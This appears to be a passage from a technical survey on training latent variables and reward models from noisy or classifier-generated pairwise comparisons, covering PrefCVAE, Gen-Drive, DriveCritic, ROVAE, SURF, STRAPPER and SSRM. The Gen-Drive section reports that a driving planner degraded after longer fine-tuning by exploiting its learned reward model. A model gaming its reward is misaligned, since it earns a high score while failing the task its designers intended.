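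An earlier version of the PrefCVAE paper suggested only Gumbel-softmax, which replaces a discrete random choice with a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through it. But it only works if the probabilities of each choice are already differentiable with respect to the paths. For human judgements, a trained classifier would still have to supply those probabilities.

### What existing driving models learned from

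Published reward models for driving give only a rough idea of how accurate an aggressiveness classifier would be, partly because people supplied few of the labels. *Gen-Drive* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) is a planner that generates several possible futures for the car and the traffic around it, then uses a Bradley-Terry reward model to choose one. The reward model's training set had 250,000 comparisons, 50 from each of 5,000 scenarios.

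To get those pairs, Huang and colleagues had the generator produce 32 different plans for each scenario. A program measured how far the plans in a pair differed and checked for collisions and for driving off the road. When that didn't settle which plan was better, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can read images, chose between them. No person compares two plans in the pipeline they describe, although they refer to "pairwise human preferences" at one point. They also don't report how often the reward model agrees with people.

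They measured driving performance instead, using nuPlan, a simulation benchmark that scores planners by a set of rules. The generator scored 0.826 when it produced a single plan. When it produced 16, the score rose to 0.851 if the reward model chose among them and fell to 0.809 if a hand-written rule did. Fine-tuning the generator against the reward model for 1,000 steps brought the score to 0.875. The reward model had learned something useful about planning, although a planner built entirely on rules scored 0.912.

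But more fine-tuning made the planner worse. After 2,000 steps it scored 0.812, lower than with no fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues suggest that the generator was exploiting the reward model, so they limited fine-tuning to 1,000 steps. The 0.875 is the best score from four stopping points, so it is probably a little too high.

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often automated methods agreed with a person about which of two driving paths was better. One author labelled 1,166 test pairs, each with the path a human driver took and an alternative from a fixed library. The pairs came from situations that a standard rule-based metric tends to misjudge, and that metric scored the preferred path higher in only 41.4% of them. A classifier trained on camera images and maps reached 64.8% agreement, and a fine-tuned vision-language model reached 76.0%.

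Song and colleagues assumed that the human driver's path was better in 2,626 of the training pairs. GPT-5 labelled the other 1,938, using instructions that gave it 82% accuracy on test pairs of the same type. If both methods had the same error rates in training as on the test set, about 12% of the training labels were wrong.

A more serious weakness of the test is that a model could beat both trained models by recognising the human driver's recorded path and always choosing it, without judging whether a manoeuvre suited the situation. The author preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78%. The training labels encourage this shortcut, which would not help in PrefCVAE, where the decoder generates both paths.

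The image-and-map classifier also chose the same path in only 55.8% of pairs when the order of the two paths was swapped. A Bradley-Terry model can't have this problem because it scores each path separately, which is a good reason to use one as PrefCVAE's oracle.

The best accuracy on human comparisons comes from robot navigation rather than road driving. *CHOP* (2026) reports a Bradley-Terry model that picked the human-preferred path in 83.0% of held-out test pairs and 87.7% of the validation pairs used to choose between network designs. The task was avoiding obstacles, where people probably agree more than they would about aggressiveness.

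*Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bases its reward on how close a generated path is to a recorded path in the desired style, so it doesn't need a learned reward model. This avoids classifier errors, but it requires recordings of every style and can't rank two paths in a scene where nobody recorded the desired style.

### Random errors weaken the latent

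Nobody has published results for PrefCVAE trained on an imperfect ranking. The results below are calculations from the loss formula, which is simple enough to work out what ranking errors would do.

Suppose a faulty process reverses the ranking with probability ρ, whatever the two paths look like. Let Δ be m(y0) − m(y1), and let g be the gradient of the correct loss, w · σ(ηΔ). Reversing the ranking changes Δ to −Δ. Because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the loss becomes w − w · σ(ηΔ), and its gradient is −g. The expected gradient is therefore

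(1 − ρ)g + ρ(−g) = (1 − 2ρ)g

With 20% of the rankings reversed, training pushes towards the right order with 60% of its original strength. If the loss weight times the use rate is 2, it then acts like 1.2. Cao and colleagues found partial control at 1 and reliable control at 1.6 but tested nothing in between, so we can't tell from their results whether 1.2 would be enough.

A developer could compensate by raising the product of the loss weight and the fraction of pairs used to 1.6/0.6, or about 2.7. At a loss weight of 16, this means using 17% of the pairs instead of 10%. The required product rises to 4 when 30% of rankings are wrong and to 8 when 40% are. At 50%, no weight is large enough, and above 50% the latent learns the reverse order.

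These figures are averages, and individual training steps would vary more. With ρ = 0.2, each pair multiplies the correct gradient by 1 or −1, which gives a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Using more pairs reduces this variation. Raising the loss weight scales up the incorrect gradients as much as the correct ones.

This calculation applies to errors that occur independently each time a pair is labelled, such as slips by human labellers. A frozen classifier always gives the same answer for the same pair, so labellers' slips affect it during training instead. In the earlier example, where flipping one label in five weakened an 80% preference to 68%, the Bradley-Terry score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The classifier still ranks the paths correctly, but the smaller gap gives the decoder a weaker gradient. Increasing η or λ can offset this.

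A classifier with 83% accuracy is not equivalent to ρ = 0.17, because accuracy depends on which of two paths scores higher, whereas PrefCVAE trains on the derivative of the score. A classifier could rank most test pairs correctly and still raise its score when a path wobbles slightly. The decoder could then learn to add wobbles, and a test on held-out pairs might not reveal the problem.

### Systematic errors change what the latent means

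Suppose people agree on how aggressive each path is, but the classifier's score is aggressiveness plus 0.5 times speed in metres per second. Take two possible paths for the same van:

| Path | Aggressiveness | Speed (m/s) | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm pass in a free lane | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| Slow cut-in | 2 | 8 | 6 |

People would call the cut-in more aggressive, but the classifier ranks the calm pass as more aggressive. When these two paths are paired, the gradient pushes the model toward producing the pass at the higher latent value and the cut-in at the lower one.

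Testing on random pairs could easily miss this mistake. Fast driving is often aggressive, so the classifier would be right on most pairs. It fails only when the calmer path is faster by more than 2 m/s for each point of difference in aggressiveness.

The decoder can raise this classifier's score by one point in two ways: by making a path one point more aggressive or 2 m/s faster. Going faster mostly means placing the points of the path further apart. A convincing cut-in needs a lane change timed to another vehicle's position. If speed is easier to change without harming reconstruction, the latent may come to represent mainly speed. In a bad case, moving along the latent could give:

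| Latent value | Aggressiveness | Speed (m/s) | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 8 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 12 | 7.0 |

The classifier's score rises with each step up in the latent value, so a violation rate calculated with the classifier would be zero, even though a person would see the van's driving become calmer. A planner that requested an aggressive van would get one driven fast but considerately, and might never check whether its own manoeuvre was safe if the van cut in. Increasing the loss weight helps with random errors, but here it would enforce the wrong order more strongly.

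STAGE's labels also depend on speed by design. The aggressiveness score increases with speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, the scoring rule adds terms for closeness to that vehicle and deviation from the lane line. On an empty road, the score therefore depends only on speed and throttle.

The main test of STAGE's style control can't show whether people would agree with that rule. Liu and colleagues used their trained style module to calculate style values for human driving, generated new driving from those values, and scored the result with the same module. The new values followed the originals closely. But any error in the module's measure of aggressiveness would affect both sets, so their agreement doesn't rule out such an error.

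Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a driver may find the same style value more aggressive in one situation than in another. For example, the same value might correspond to full acceleration from a standstill or a slow turn at an intersection. PrefCVAE avoids part of this problem because both paths in a pair start from the same traffic. People labelling data for a replacement classifier should also compare paths within one scene. Otherwise, the classifier may learn to treat driving on a fast road as aggressive.

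### Generated paths unlike the labelled ones

The speed formula works on any path, however unusual, while a classifier is likely to be reliable only on paths similar to those people labelled. Cao and colleagues consider it an advantage that PrefCVAE can generate plausible paths that do not appear in the data, but a classifier used as the oracle would probably score these paths least reliably.

The preference loss also pushes the decoder towards more extreme outputs, since it sets no target for the gap between two paths. In the earlier version's experiments, the base model's average speed barely changed across the latent's range, from 3.16 to 3.17 m/s. With the preference loss applied to all pairs, it ran from 1.63 to 4.86 m/s. In models with eight latent dimensions, doubling the loss weight from 16 to 32 increased the gap between the lowest and highest average speeds from 3.3 to 4.5 m/s,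 but with 32 dimensions it made almost no difference. Raising the weight to compensate for noisy labels may therefore also move the generated paths further from the labelled ones.

A classifier bias that is small within the labelled range can dominate the ranking outside it. In the aggressiveness example, suppose people labelled only paths of up to 12 m/s and the classifier applies the same rule to faster ones. It would give a completely calm path at 20 m/s a score of 10, but a dangerous cut-in at 8 m/s, with an aggressiveness of 5, a score of only 9.

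Training also pushes the generator towards paths that the classifier scores too highly, which would explain Gen-Drive's decline after 1,000 steps. The decline occurred even though Huang and colleagues had trained the reward model on the generator's own plans and added a penalty for straying from recorded driving. PrefCVAE's reconstruction loss also favours realistic paths, but it applies when the decoder reproduces a recorded future, so it doesn't directly constrain the extra paths that the program generates for the preference loss.

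One remedy is to have people label some of the newly generated pairs, then refit the classifier and continue training. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023), which trained a reward model on human preferences about simulated traffic, suggests updating the preference data and the reward model in this way. It also suggests training a separate reward model for each traffic generator. Both approaches would reduce the mismatch between labelled and generated paths but would require more human work.

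### Checking the latent axis with people

Because the classifier may share the latent's errors, people need to judge the trained model's outputs. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) did this with a model of personal driving style, although it trained the model on questionnaires instead of pairwise comparisons. Thirty people drove in a simulator and answered questions about how aggressively they drive. The model represented each person's style as three numbers and learned a direction in that space that predicted the questionnaire score.

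Another 24 people then drove the simulator and rode in it as it drove in four styles. One imitated their own driving. Two others shifted that style along the aggressiveness direction, making it 15 points more or less aggressive on a questionnaire scale from 11 to 55. The fourth changed the style at right angles to that direction, which kept the predicted aggressiveness constant. Participants rated the upward shift more aggressive than the imitation and the downward shift less aggressive. They rated the fourth style about as aggressive as their own driving, which suggests that they weren't just responding to any change in style.

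However, these ratings can't separate aggressiveness from speed. Average speed ranged from 54.5 to 78.6 mph along the aggressiveness direction, and speed had a correlation of 0.49 with position along that direction. The more aggressive version also drove faster than the imitation, so participants may have judged it partly, or even mostly, by its speed.

The basic check for PrefCVAE would use scenes that neither the decoder nor the classifier had trained on. Researchers would generate paths at latent values such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, keep the other latent dimensions fixed, and ask people which of two paths was more aggressive. They should randomize the order of the paths and hide the latent values. The human violation rate would be the share of pairs in which people chose the path with the lower value. In the bad case above, it would be close to 100%, even though the classifier's violation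 rate was zero.

A second check should remove the difference in speed by keeping the shape of the path generated at 0.1 but speeding it up to match the average speed of the path at 0.9. If people then chose the 0.9 path only about half the time, the latent probably controls little besides speed. The sped-up path has to remain physically plausible, or people may judge it aggressive for the wrong reason. Another useful check would copy MAVERIC's right-angle control by changing the other latent dimensions while keeping the aggressiveness latent fixed. People should then see no consistent change in aggressiveness.

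Four hundred independent judgements would be enough to detect a moderate preference, since random choices would give a result between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time. Several people should judge each pair to measure disagreement, which Song and colleagues couldn't do with a single labeller. If people are split over paths at 0.1 and 0.9, the latent may have failed, or they may have different ideas of aggressive driving. Asking the same people to compare recorded paths with obvious differences in driving style would help show which explanation is right.

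## ROVAE: learning a latent factor from unreliable comparisons

A doctor comparing two patients' lung scans can often tell who is sicker without being able to score the severity of either illness, but will sometimes be wrong. *Robust Ordinal VAE* (Chen and Batmanghelich, 2019) introduces a variational autoencoder for comparisons like these. ROVAE reserves one latent variable for the factor that people compare, such as severity, and estimates how reliable each comparison is. Unlike PrefCVAE, which ranks paths that its own decoder generates, ROVAE learns from comparisons of recorded examples, so people could label every pair before training starts.

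In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (2020), the same researchers had already built a model that learned from judgements of how similar two examples were. It could not discount bad labels, and its performance fell as they added noise to the labels.

### How ROVAE discounts a label

The encoder turns each image into a single number u, which should capture the chosen factor, and a vector v, which holds whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the image. For a comparison that places image i above image j, the loss is

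loss = −log σ(s(uᵢ − uⱼ))

With s = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with u as the score. In ROVAE, s is a trust score that varies between comparisons. If s is 0, the loss is 0.69 whatever the latent values are, so the label has no effect on u. If s is 100, a gap of 0.05 in the labelled order gives a loss of 0.007, and the same gap in the reverse order gives a loss of about 5.

The trust score can't be negative, because ROVAE computes it as w². The prior distribution of w is a bell curve with mean 10 and variance 1, so trust starts at around 100. The encoder estimates u and v from one image and w from both images in a pair. Each estimate is a bell curve, and the training program samples from it by multiplying random noise by the standard deviation and adding the result to the mean. Gradients can then pass through the sample to the network that produced the mean and standard deviation.

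The full loss is the sum of the reconstruction error, the comparison loss multiplied by a weight α, and KL terms for the latent variables and for w. The KL term for w penalizes distrusting a label. If the current latent values contradict a label by 0.5, the comparison loss at w = 10 is 50. If we treat w as a single value and set α to 1, the sum of the comparison loss and the KL term is smallest at w = 5, which cuts the trust score from 100 to 25. With α = 10, the score falls to about 1.6. A label that agrees with the latent values by 0.5 keeps its score of 100.

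The trust score therefore measures how well a label agrees with the encoder's current estimates, which are close to random when training begins. The score can identify wrong labels only after the labels as a whole have moved the encoder in roughly the right direction, which requires most of them to be right.

### Tests with corrupted labels

Chen and Batmanghelich tested ROVAE on four image collections for which they knew the true factor: the lighting angle in photographs of faces, the rotation of chairs, the rotation of cars, and people's ages. They computed 5,000 comparisons for each collection from the true values. For the chairs, that is about two in every million possible pairs.

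They then corrupted the labels, either by flipping each one with a fixed probability or by adding random noise to both true values before comparing them. The added noise causes mistakes mainly on close pairs.

They used the mutual information gap to measure how well the factor was isolated in u. This metric subtracts the most information that any single element of v carries about the true factor from the information that u carries about it, then divides by the factor's entropy. A value of 1 would mean that u determines the factor and no element of v reveals anything about it, while a negative value means that some element of v is more informative than u. They also measured how well u predicted the factor's true value on held-out images.

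The main comparison was with an otherwise similar model that fixes s at 1. At low noise, ROVAE was not always better. At moderate noise it did better on both measures, and at high noise both models failed. With 20% of the chair labels flipped, changing u in ROVAE rotated the generated chairs, while changing it in the other model rotated them less.

This comparison changes two things, since ROVAE's trust scores vary and also start at 100 instead of 1. To help separate them, Chen and Batmanghelich kept the mean of w at 10 and shrank its variance, which holds every trust score near 100. Performance fell, so the variation in trust seems to help. Too large a variance also hurt performance, because ROVAE then ignored nearly all the labels. With clean labels, the choice of variance hardly mattered, so a developer couldn't find a good value by tuning on clean data.

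On the chairs, 5.6% of labels had a trust score below 1 when none were flipped, 23.7% when 20% were flipped, and 42.1% when 40% were flipped. These shares are close to the true error rates, but they don't show whether ROVAE ignored the right labels. With 20% flipped, about 1,000 labels were wrong and ROVAE ignored about 1,185, so at least 185 of the ignored labels were correct.

Neither kind of noise favoured any feature of the images, so the tests cover the mistakes of tired or hesitant people but not the errors of a biased classifier.

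### Lung scans

Chen and Batmanghelich also applied ROVAE to scans of people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They took the comparisons from GOLD, a five-step clinical grade based on airflow, so again no person compared any pairs. The labels were noisy because lungs can look similar on a scan even when the patients' airflow is very different.

The table shows how well each model's latent variable predicted three measures of disease on held-out patients. The last column uses the GOLD grade as the predictor instead. The first row gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and the other rows give r².

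| Measure | ROVAE | Trust fixed at 1 | GOLD grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOLD grade | 0.663 | 0.542 | 1.00 |
| Destroyed lung tissue | 0.491 | 0.322 | 0.244 |
| Trapped gas | 0.558 | 0.401 | 0.398 |

ROVAE predicted tissue damage about twice as well as the GOLD grades used to label its comparisons. Chen and Batmanghelich attribute this to ROVAE ignoring some of the noisy comparisons. But the version that treats every label as correct also beat the GOLD grade on tissue damage and matched it on trapped gas, so part of the advantage comes from the scans. Radiologists usually measure both quantities on scans, whereas the GOLD grade comes from a breathing test.

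### What ranked pairs can guarantee

These experiments don't settle whether comparisons guarantee that a latent variable has its intended meaning or only make it likely. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved that ranked pairs guarantee half of what a developer would want.

They distinguish two properties of a latent variable, consistency and restrictiveness. A variable meant to control the size of an object in an image is consistent if fixing it fixes the size, whatever values the other latent variables take. It is restrictive if changing it changes only the size. They prove that the ranked latent variable is consistent in a generator that exactly reproduces the joint distribution of pairs of examples and their labels.

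The proof works by contradiction. Suppose two generated objects have the same latent value, 0.5, but sizes 3 and 4 because their other latent variables differ. Small changes in the latent value change the size only slightly, so we can raise the smaller object's value to 0.51 and lower the larger one's to 0.49, and the object with the higher latent value will still be smaller. The generator would produce pairs like this with positive probability and label them in the wrong order. The real data contain no such pairs, which contradicts the assumption that the generator matches the data.

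Shu and colleagues also prove that ranking one factor does not guarantee restrictiveness. In their counterexample, each data point consists of an angle and an independent position drawn uniformly from a disc. A generator that rotates the position by the angle produces exactly the same distribution of data, because a uniform disc looks the same after any rotation. The labels for the angle are all correct, yet changing the angle's latent variable also moves the position. Similarly, a latent variable for severity could also change a patient's build. Ranking pairs on every factor rules this out but multiplies the labelling work.

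Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on images of simple shapes and found that consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, even though each model's training data targeted only one of them. They attribute the correlation to the design of the models, so a developer can't count on it with another architecture.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The labels match the true order of the factor with probability 1.
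- The two examples in a pair are independent draws from the same data.
- The example contains enough information to recover every factor exactly.
- The generator and encoder are continuous, apart from discrete factors, and the generator matches the data distribution exactly.

A finite training set can only approximate the last condition, and five thousand noisy comparisons don't meet the first.

### When a classifier repeats the same mistake

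Random flips violate the assumption about correct labels, but as long as most labels are right, enough data still reveals the true order.

A classifier can violate the same assumption without any sign of it in the labels. Suppose it judges severity perfectly but adds 0.5 to its score for every scan from an older machine. A patient with a severity of 2.0 scanned on an older machine then scores 2.5 and outranks a patient with a severity of 2.3 scanned on a newer one. The classifier makes the same mistake on every similar pair, so its labels are still perfectly consistent, but they rank patients by severity plus 0.5 for an older machine instead of by severity alone.

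All the other assumptions can still hold, since the pairs can be independent and the scans can reveal both the severity and the machine. The proof by Shu and colleagues then guarantees that the latent variable will follow the classifier's quantity instead of severity. If the classifier's preferences are circular, the theorem guarantees nothing about the latent variable.

ROVAE's trust scores wouldn't reveal the mistake either. The encoder can make the latent values consistent with every label by giving scans from the older machine a slightly higher u, so all the labels keep their high trust scores. If a doctor corrected a few of the affected pairs, ROVAE would tend to discount the corrected labels because they would conflict with the rest.

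### Later work on unreliable comparisons

Several recent methods estimate the reliability of individual labels when training language models. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each label as being in one of three hidden states: clean, flipped or tied. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and model the probability of the recorded choice as

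P(recorded choice) = wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

where p is the model's own probability for that choice. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses it. ROVAE can ignore a label but has no way to reverse one.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such method can detect flipped labels from one label per pair. Even if the true score gap d is known, when flipped and correct labels are equally common, the best possible test for a flip errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). For a pair on which people prefer A 80% of the time, the error rate is 20%, because a vote for B could be a flipped label or an honest minority opinion. ROVAE faces the same limit whenever it has one label per pair and the people labelling them are unsure.

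Their simulations compare random flips with flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference. The table gives the angle between the learned and true preference directions, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

| Training method | Random flips | Feature-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.150 | 0.153 |
| Ordinary DPO loss | 0.383 | 0.591 |
| Reliability weights | 0.378 | 0.566 |

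Feature-dependent flips did more damage, and the weights repaired little of it. The weights cut the overall error substantially (from 0.632 to 0.381 under random flips), but mostly by correcting the strength of the learned preference rather than its direction. The theory applies only if the first fit already points in roughly the right direction, and Luo and colleagues note that a minority of feature-dependent flips can prevent this.

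They also trained a small language model on chatbot comparisons, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They used the Skywork reward model, built by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, to compare the small model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, the small model won 34.5% of the time when trained with ordinary DPO and 55.1% when trained with the weighted method.

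The weighted method probably did not win by finding the wrong labels. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones, and it won 52.8% of the time even when no labels were flipped. *PLC-DPO* did equally well on average, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than expected by chance. Both methods may help mainly by reducing the influence of labels that are hard for the model to fit, whether or not those labels are wrong.

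Robotics provides more direct evidence that correlated errors are a risk. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) corrupted 10–40% of the comparisons of simulated robot movements, with the chance of an error depending on features such as how similar the movements were. In most settings, RIME, a method designed to filter out random label errors, did worse than methods with no filter. But some of these errors were no harder to filter than random ones. On one of the simulated robots, RIME handled errors that depended on the size of the joint forces better than random errors.

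Estimating reliability per rater avoids some of the limits of a single label. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) extends the Bradley-Terry model with a quality score for each rater, the probability that the rater makes an informed judgement, estimated from all of that rater's labels. But if one classifier supplies every label, no other rater can disagree with it, and the model could treat the classifier's consistent bias as informed judgement.

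Detecting that bias requires information from outside the labels. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors that should determine a reward from spurious ones, and proves that the relevant factors can be recovered under certain conditions. One condition is that the learned representation be independent of the environment the data came from. In the scanner example, the environments could be hospitals with different shares of older machines. If severity had the same distribution at every hospital, a latent variable that included the half-point bonus would not, so the condition would rule it out. But if the hospital with the older machines also had sicker patients, the condition would rule out severity itself.

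## SURF: keeping only the pairs the classifier is confident about

ROVAE estimates how much to trust labels that come from elsewhere. When a classifier supplies the labels, its predicted probabilities offer a simpler measure. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trained simulated robots from fewer comparisons by keeping only the pairs where the classifier predicted the winner with near certainty.

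The robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries movements and shifts towards those that earn more reward. A reward formula is hard to write for many tasks, so the reward comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to comparisons of short behaviour clips. The model gives each time step a reward between −1 and 1, and a clip's score is the sum of its steps' rewards.

### The algorithm

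SURF builds on PEBBLE, an earlier method that collects comparisons while the robot trains and rescores all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. SURF alters only how the reward model learns:

1. A teacher compares the pairs of clips on which three reward models disagree most, and the training program fits the models to the answers.
2. The program draws random pairs from the robot's past behaviour, 10 to 100 times as many as the teacher labelled, and predicts the winner of each.
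3. It ignores every pair whose predicted winner has a probability no higher than a threshold τ.
4. It crops the clips in all the remaining pairs, labelled and pseudo-labelled, from 60 time steps to between 45 and 55. Both clips in a pair keep the same length, because a longer clip would add up more rewards.
5. It updates the reward models on both kinds of pair, and the robot continues training on the new rewards.

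The loss is

loss = CE(labelled pair, teacher's label) + λ · CE(unlabelled pair, predicted winner) · 1[confidence > τ]

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and the last factor is 1 if the pair passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.99 for most tasks and 0.999 for three of them.

These thresholds are less strict than they look. A confidence of 0.99 requires a score gap of log 99, or 4.6. Over 60 steps, that is an average difference of 0.08 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1.

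In SURF, the teacher and the student are the same network, so a pseudo-label always agrees with what the network already predicts. A confident pseudo-label also has little effect on training, because the gradient with respect to the score gap is 1 minus the predicted probability. The gradient for a pair at 0.99 is a fiftieth of the gradient for a pair at 0.5. Park and colleagues describe the effect as entropy minimisation, meaning that the pseudo-labels make the network more certain about unlabelled pairs. Cropping makes this less circular, because the network predicts the winner from the full clips but trains on the cropped ones, where it may be less sure.

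### Results with and without pseudo-labels

Park and colleagues tested SURF on six tasks for a robot arm and three walking or running tasks, with five runs each. The arm tasks used between 400 and 10,000 comparisons. On the window-opening task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to do as well as a standard algorithm trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed about 2,500. SURF matched that algorithm on four of the six arm tasks.

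The walking and running tasks used 100 or 1,000 comparisons, which Park and colleagues say would take a person a few minutes. That seems optimistic for 1,000. If comparing two clips took as long as comparing two paintings did (10.7 seconds), 1,000 comparisons would take about three hours.

On a walking task with 100 comparisons, adding only pseudo-labels to PEBBLE made the robot learn faster and finish with a higher reward. Adding only cropping also helped, and adding both, as SURF does, worked best. The pattern was the same on two arm tasks. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with only 50 or 100 comparisons. Of the four confidence thresholds tried on the walking task, only the lowest, 0.95, did noticeably worse.

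A later comparison was much less favourable to SURF. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, ran SURF and PEBBLE on six tasks and divided each score by that of an algorithm trained on the true reward. SURF averaged 0.43 and PEBBLE 0.53. Bai and colleagues were presenting a competing method, and they allowed only 100 comparisons for the window task. But SURF also scored lower than PEBBLE, 0.55 against 0.70, on the same three walking and running tasks that Park and colleagues used. So pseudo-labels don't reliably help, even with an error-free teacher.

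Bai and colleagues also note that, with hard labels, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score gap grows. This makes a model with few labelled pairs overconfident, which matters for any confidence threshold. Their remedy is to train towards a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1, which makes the ideal gap log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.05, that gap is 2.9 and the confidence is 0.95. A model that learned this perfectly would never pass SURF's threshold of 0.99, so a developer combining the two methods would have to lower the threshold.

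### A teacher that never hesitates

In the main SURF experiments, a program made all the comparisons instead of people. It added up the true rewards in each clip and always chose the clip with the higher total. Park and colleagues acknowledge that human teachers would be ideal, but say that using them would make it hard to evaluate algorithms quickly and quantitatively.

The scripted teacher suits SURF better than people would. Its preferences are deterministic, so the true probability for every pair is 0 or 1, and making a correct prediction more confident always brings it closer to the truth. People often disagree. Where two raters pick the same winner only 63% of the time, as with some chatbot answers, a confidence of 0.99 is justified for few pairs. A calibrated classifier would keep hardly any pairs, and an overconfident one would keep pairs on which people are split.

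The teacher also judged clips by adding up the rewards at each step, as the reward model does. A person might judge a clip by its worst moment or by how it ends, and the experiments don't show whether SURF would work with such judgments.

### What a confidence threshold can promise

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 new pairs and 400 of them pass a confidence threshold of 0.9. If the classifier is calibrated on pairs like these, we should expect at most 40 of the 400 labels to be wrong. If the average confidence across the 400 is 0.96, we should expect 16 to be wrong.

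If the classifier is overconfident, the threshold gives no such limit. A classifier that is right on only 75% of the pairs that pass would produce about 100 wrong labels.

Even a calibrated classifier can make systematic mistakes. In the driving example, suppose 40 of the 400 pairs compare a fast, calm path with a slower but more aggressive cut-in. A classifier biased towards speed could get all 40 wrong and the other 360 right. Its accuracy would be exactly 90%, so a calibration check on the whole set could miss the problem, but the student would learn the wrong answer for every such pair.

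Pairs without a clear winner rarely pass the confidence threshold. SURF partly compensates by asking the teacher to label the pairs on which its reward models disagree. West-of-N, a method for language models, instead seeks out easy comparisons by pairing the best and worst of many responses.

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the pairs that passed. If 25% of the classifier's labels were wrong, 100 human judgements would usually reveal 17 to 33 mistakes, well above the ten or fewer that a calibrated classifier should make. Human labels can also help correct the synthetic ones, as in DeDPO.

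Some newer methods try to make the confidence more reliable. *PerSPL* (2026) learns from several users and calibrates confidence separately for each, using only that user's labelled comparisons, before it selects pseudo-labels. However, the reward model trains on those same comparisons, so it may separate them more cleanly than new ones and still be overconfident. *ConsistRM* (2026) checks whether the model's current preference agrees with the average of its past pseudo-labels for the same input, and assigns a neutral label if it doesn't. This catches predictions that change over time, but not a stable bias that produces the same wrong answer every time.

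### The similarity trap

A small difference between two clips can reverse a person's preference. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three cars. One drives straight and avoids a pedestrian, another drives almost the same way but hits the pedestrian, and the third weaves but avoids the pedestrian. People would prefer the safe, straight driver to the weaving one, and the weaving one to the driver who hits the pedestrian. These two comparisons give a network nearly identical inputs but have opposite answers. Kang and colleagues call this the similarity trap.

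Consistency regularisation, a technique from image recognition, trains a network to give the same answer when its input changes slightly. It is less reliable for driving, because a slightly different drive may end in a collision, whereas a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a small change in brightness. SURF's cropping also assumes that a small change to the input leaves the correct answer the same. If the program crops out the collision, it trains on a clip with no collision and still labels it the loser.

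The threshold can also skew the pseudo-labels. An early reward model may score the two straight drivers almost equally and predict a preference close to 0.5, so the pair never passes. The pseudo-labels would then contain many comparisons about weaving and few about collisions. Without a threshold, the student would train on the 0.5 itself, which Kang and colleagues warn would make it harder to learn which step was fatal.

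Kang and colleagues added four semi-supervised methods to PEBBLE. Three of them used consistency regularisation and multiplied the robot's state by a random number between 0.995 and 1.005. All four methods improved results on two walking tasks, but the three consistency methods did poorly on two arm tasks. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity trap, because handling objects requires precision. The results fit this explanation, although arm tasks also differ from walking in other ways.

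Their remedy, peer regularisation, subtracts a second loss term:

loss = CE(pair, its own label) − CE(pair, the label of another random pair)

The other pair's label contains no information about this pair, so the second term penalises the network for fitting that label. If the two possible labels are equally common, the average loss simplifies to −(y − ½)d, where y is the label's probability that A wins and d is A's score minus B's. This loss has no minimum. Whenever y is above ½, training keeps widening the gap, so even a pseudo-label of 0.6 makes the network nearly certain that A wins.

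Kang and colleagues want this effect because it forces the network to choose between clips that look alike. But it also destroys calibration, so a confidence threshold no longer shows which labels are likely to be correct. If the network slightly favours the wrong clip early in training, peer regularisation makes it confident in that mistake.

STRAPPER matched or beat SURF on four arm tasks, but adding peer regularisation made the results worse on the two walking tasks. Kang and colleagues used a scripted teacher, which they list as a limitation. In one set of tests, they made the teacher more like a human by adding random mistakes and ties, and STRAPPER was more robust than the other methods. None of the tasks involved driving, so the pedestrian example is untested.

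### SSRM: confident labels for chatbot answers

He, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to language models in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. Their method, SSRM, trains a preference classifier that reads both answers together. In each of three rounds, it uses the classifier to label the unlabelled pairs, keeps those with confidence above 0.8, and retrains the classifier on the enlarged set.

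Each round restarts from the original language model, so the new student's predictions don't already match the pseudo-labels, and a wrong label can change the student as much as a right one. In SURF, by contrast, confident labels barely change the network because its predictions already match them.

For two of their three models, He and colleagues took about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. The third was PairRM, an existing preference classifier, which they trained further using only pseudo-labels. The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench, which has 2,985 test pairs in four categories, including "Chat Hard".

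| Model | Labelled pairs | Average before | Average after | With all labels | Chat Hard before | Chat Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 40.8 | 59.2 |
| PairRM | 0 | 58.0 | 70.1 | – | 53.3 | 43.0 |

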